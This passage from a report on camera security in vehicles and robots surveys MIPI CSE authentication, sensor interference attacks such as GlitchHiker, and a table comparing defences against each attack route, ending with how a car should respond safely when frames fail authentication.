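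The specification for commands followed in December 2025, according to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. The alliance planned updates for 2026 that would halve the number of steps in the initial handshake. This would help cars, where a reversing camera has to work soon after the driver starts up.

Some manufacturers already sell compatible parts. *CMOS image sensor supports MIPI CSE 2.0 cybersecurity standard* (Traiger, 2025) reports that OMNIVISION announced an eight-megapixel sensor that supports the 2024 specification, for use in exterior car cameras. Synopsys' *Securing Camera Data* introduces a security product for the same specification. The sensor maker onsemi began adding security features in 2018, according to Embedded Computing Design's *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors in ADAS*. These announcements show that the technology is available, but not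 how many vehicles use it. Adoption outside cars is even less certain because the framework was designed mainly for the long cables inside vehicles, although MIPI Alliance says it also suits other machines with CSI-2 cameras.

### Which defence covers which route

Authentication at the sensor can detect radio interference only if the interference alters the image after the sensor has calculated an authentication tag. GlitchHiker corrupts data on its way from the sensor to the processor, so the damaged frame fails the check if the sensor has already calculated the tag. Interference with a CCD sensor's analogue signal happens before there are any digital values to tag, so the sensor produces a valid tag for the false image. Authentication would also miss the rainbow-coloured bands on CMOS sensors if the signal acts directly on the pixels, as the researchers suspect.

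The table compares the defences for each route. "Detection" includes restoring the image after an alarm.

| Route | Tolerance up to ε | Detection | Comparing sensors | Source authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Little: stickers and paint usually change pixels by more than ε | Little: a sticker moves naturally with the sign | Partial: radar can find a hidden car but can't read a sign | None: the camera records the altered scene correctly |
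| Sensor interference | Little: colour strips and projected light exceed small bounds | Partial: sudden strips stand out, and covered pixels reveal some radio signals | Good if the other sensor is unaffected | Partial: it catches damage after tagging but certifies earlier damage |
| Image software | Partial: it resists faint patterns but not replaced frames | Partial: malware can make plausible changes or act after the detector | Partial: it fails if the malware controls both sensors' data | Partial: it catches changes before the check but not after it |
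| Link | Partial: it resists faint patterns but not replaced frames | Partial: it may notice a jump but miss a convincing replay | Good if the other sensor's data take a separate route | Good: tags and counters reveal changes and replays |
| Simulator | Little: training can plant a trigger larger than ε | Little: the developer may have no clean images for comparison | None if the simulator creates all the readings | None: no physical sensor produced the images |

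The table's entry for authentication on the link holds only if the receiver can check the frame as the sensor tagged it. If the robot resizes or compresses the image first, trusted software has to check the old tag and create a new one. For simulators, inspecting the code is more useful than any defence in the table.

Combining defences could close some of these gaps. A car could authenticate its camera images to block false frames inserted between the camera and the processor, and compare the images with radar data to catch some attacks on the lens or the road. Robust training could then reduce the effect of small changes that get past both checks. Malware could still interfere after the images are authenticated, so the image software and the policy also need protection from other programs on the computer.

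A system that uses detection or authentication also needs a safe response when images fail the check. onsemi (2023) leaves this response to the system's processor, because the right one differs between systems. A slow delivery robot can stop. A car on a motorway travels about 30 metres in a second, and sudden braking may cause an accident, so the car needs enough information from other sensors to slow down and pull over. An attacker who can no longer show the car a false road can still force it to stop by corrupting its frames.
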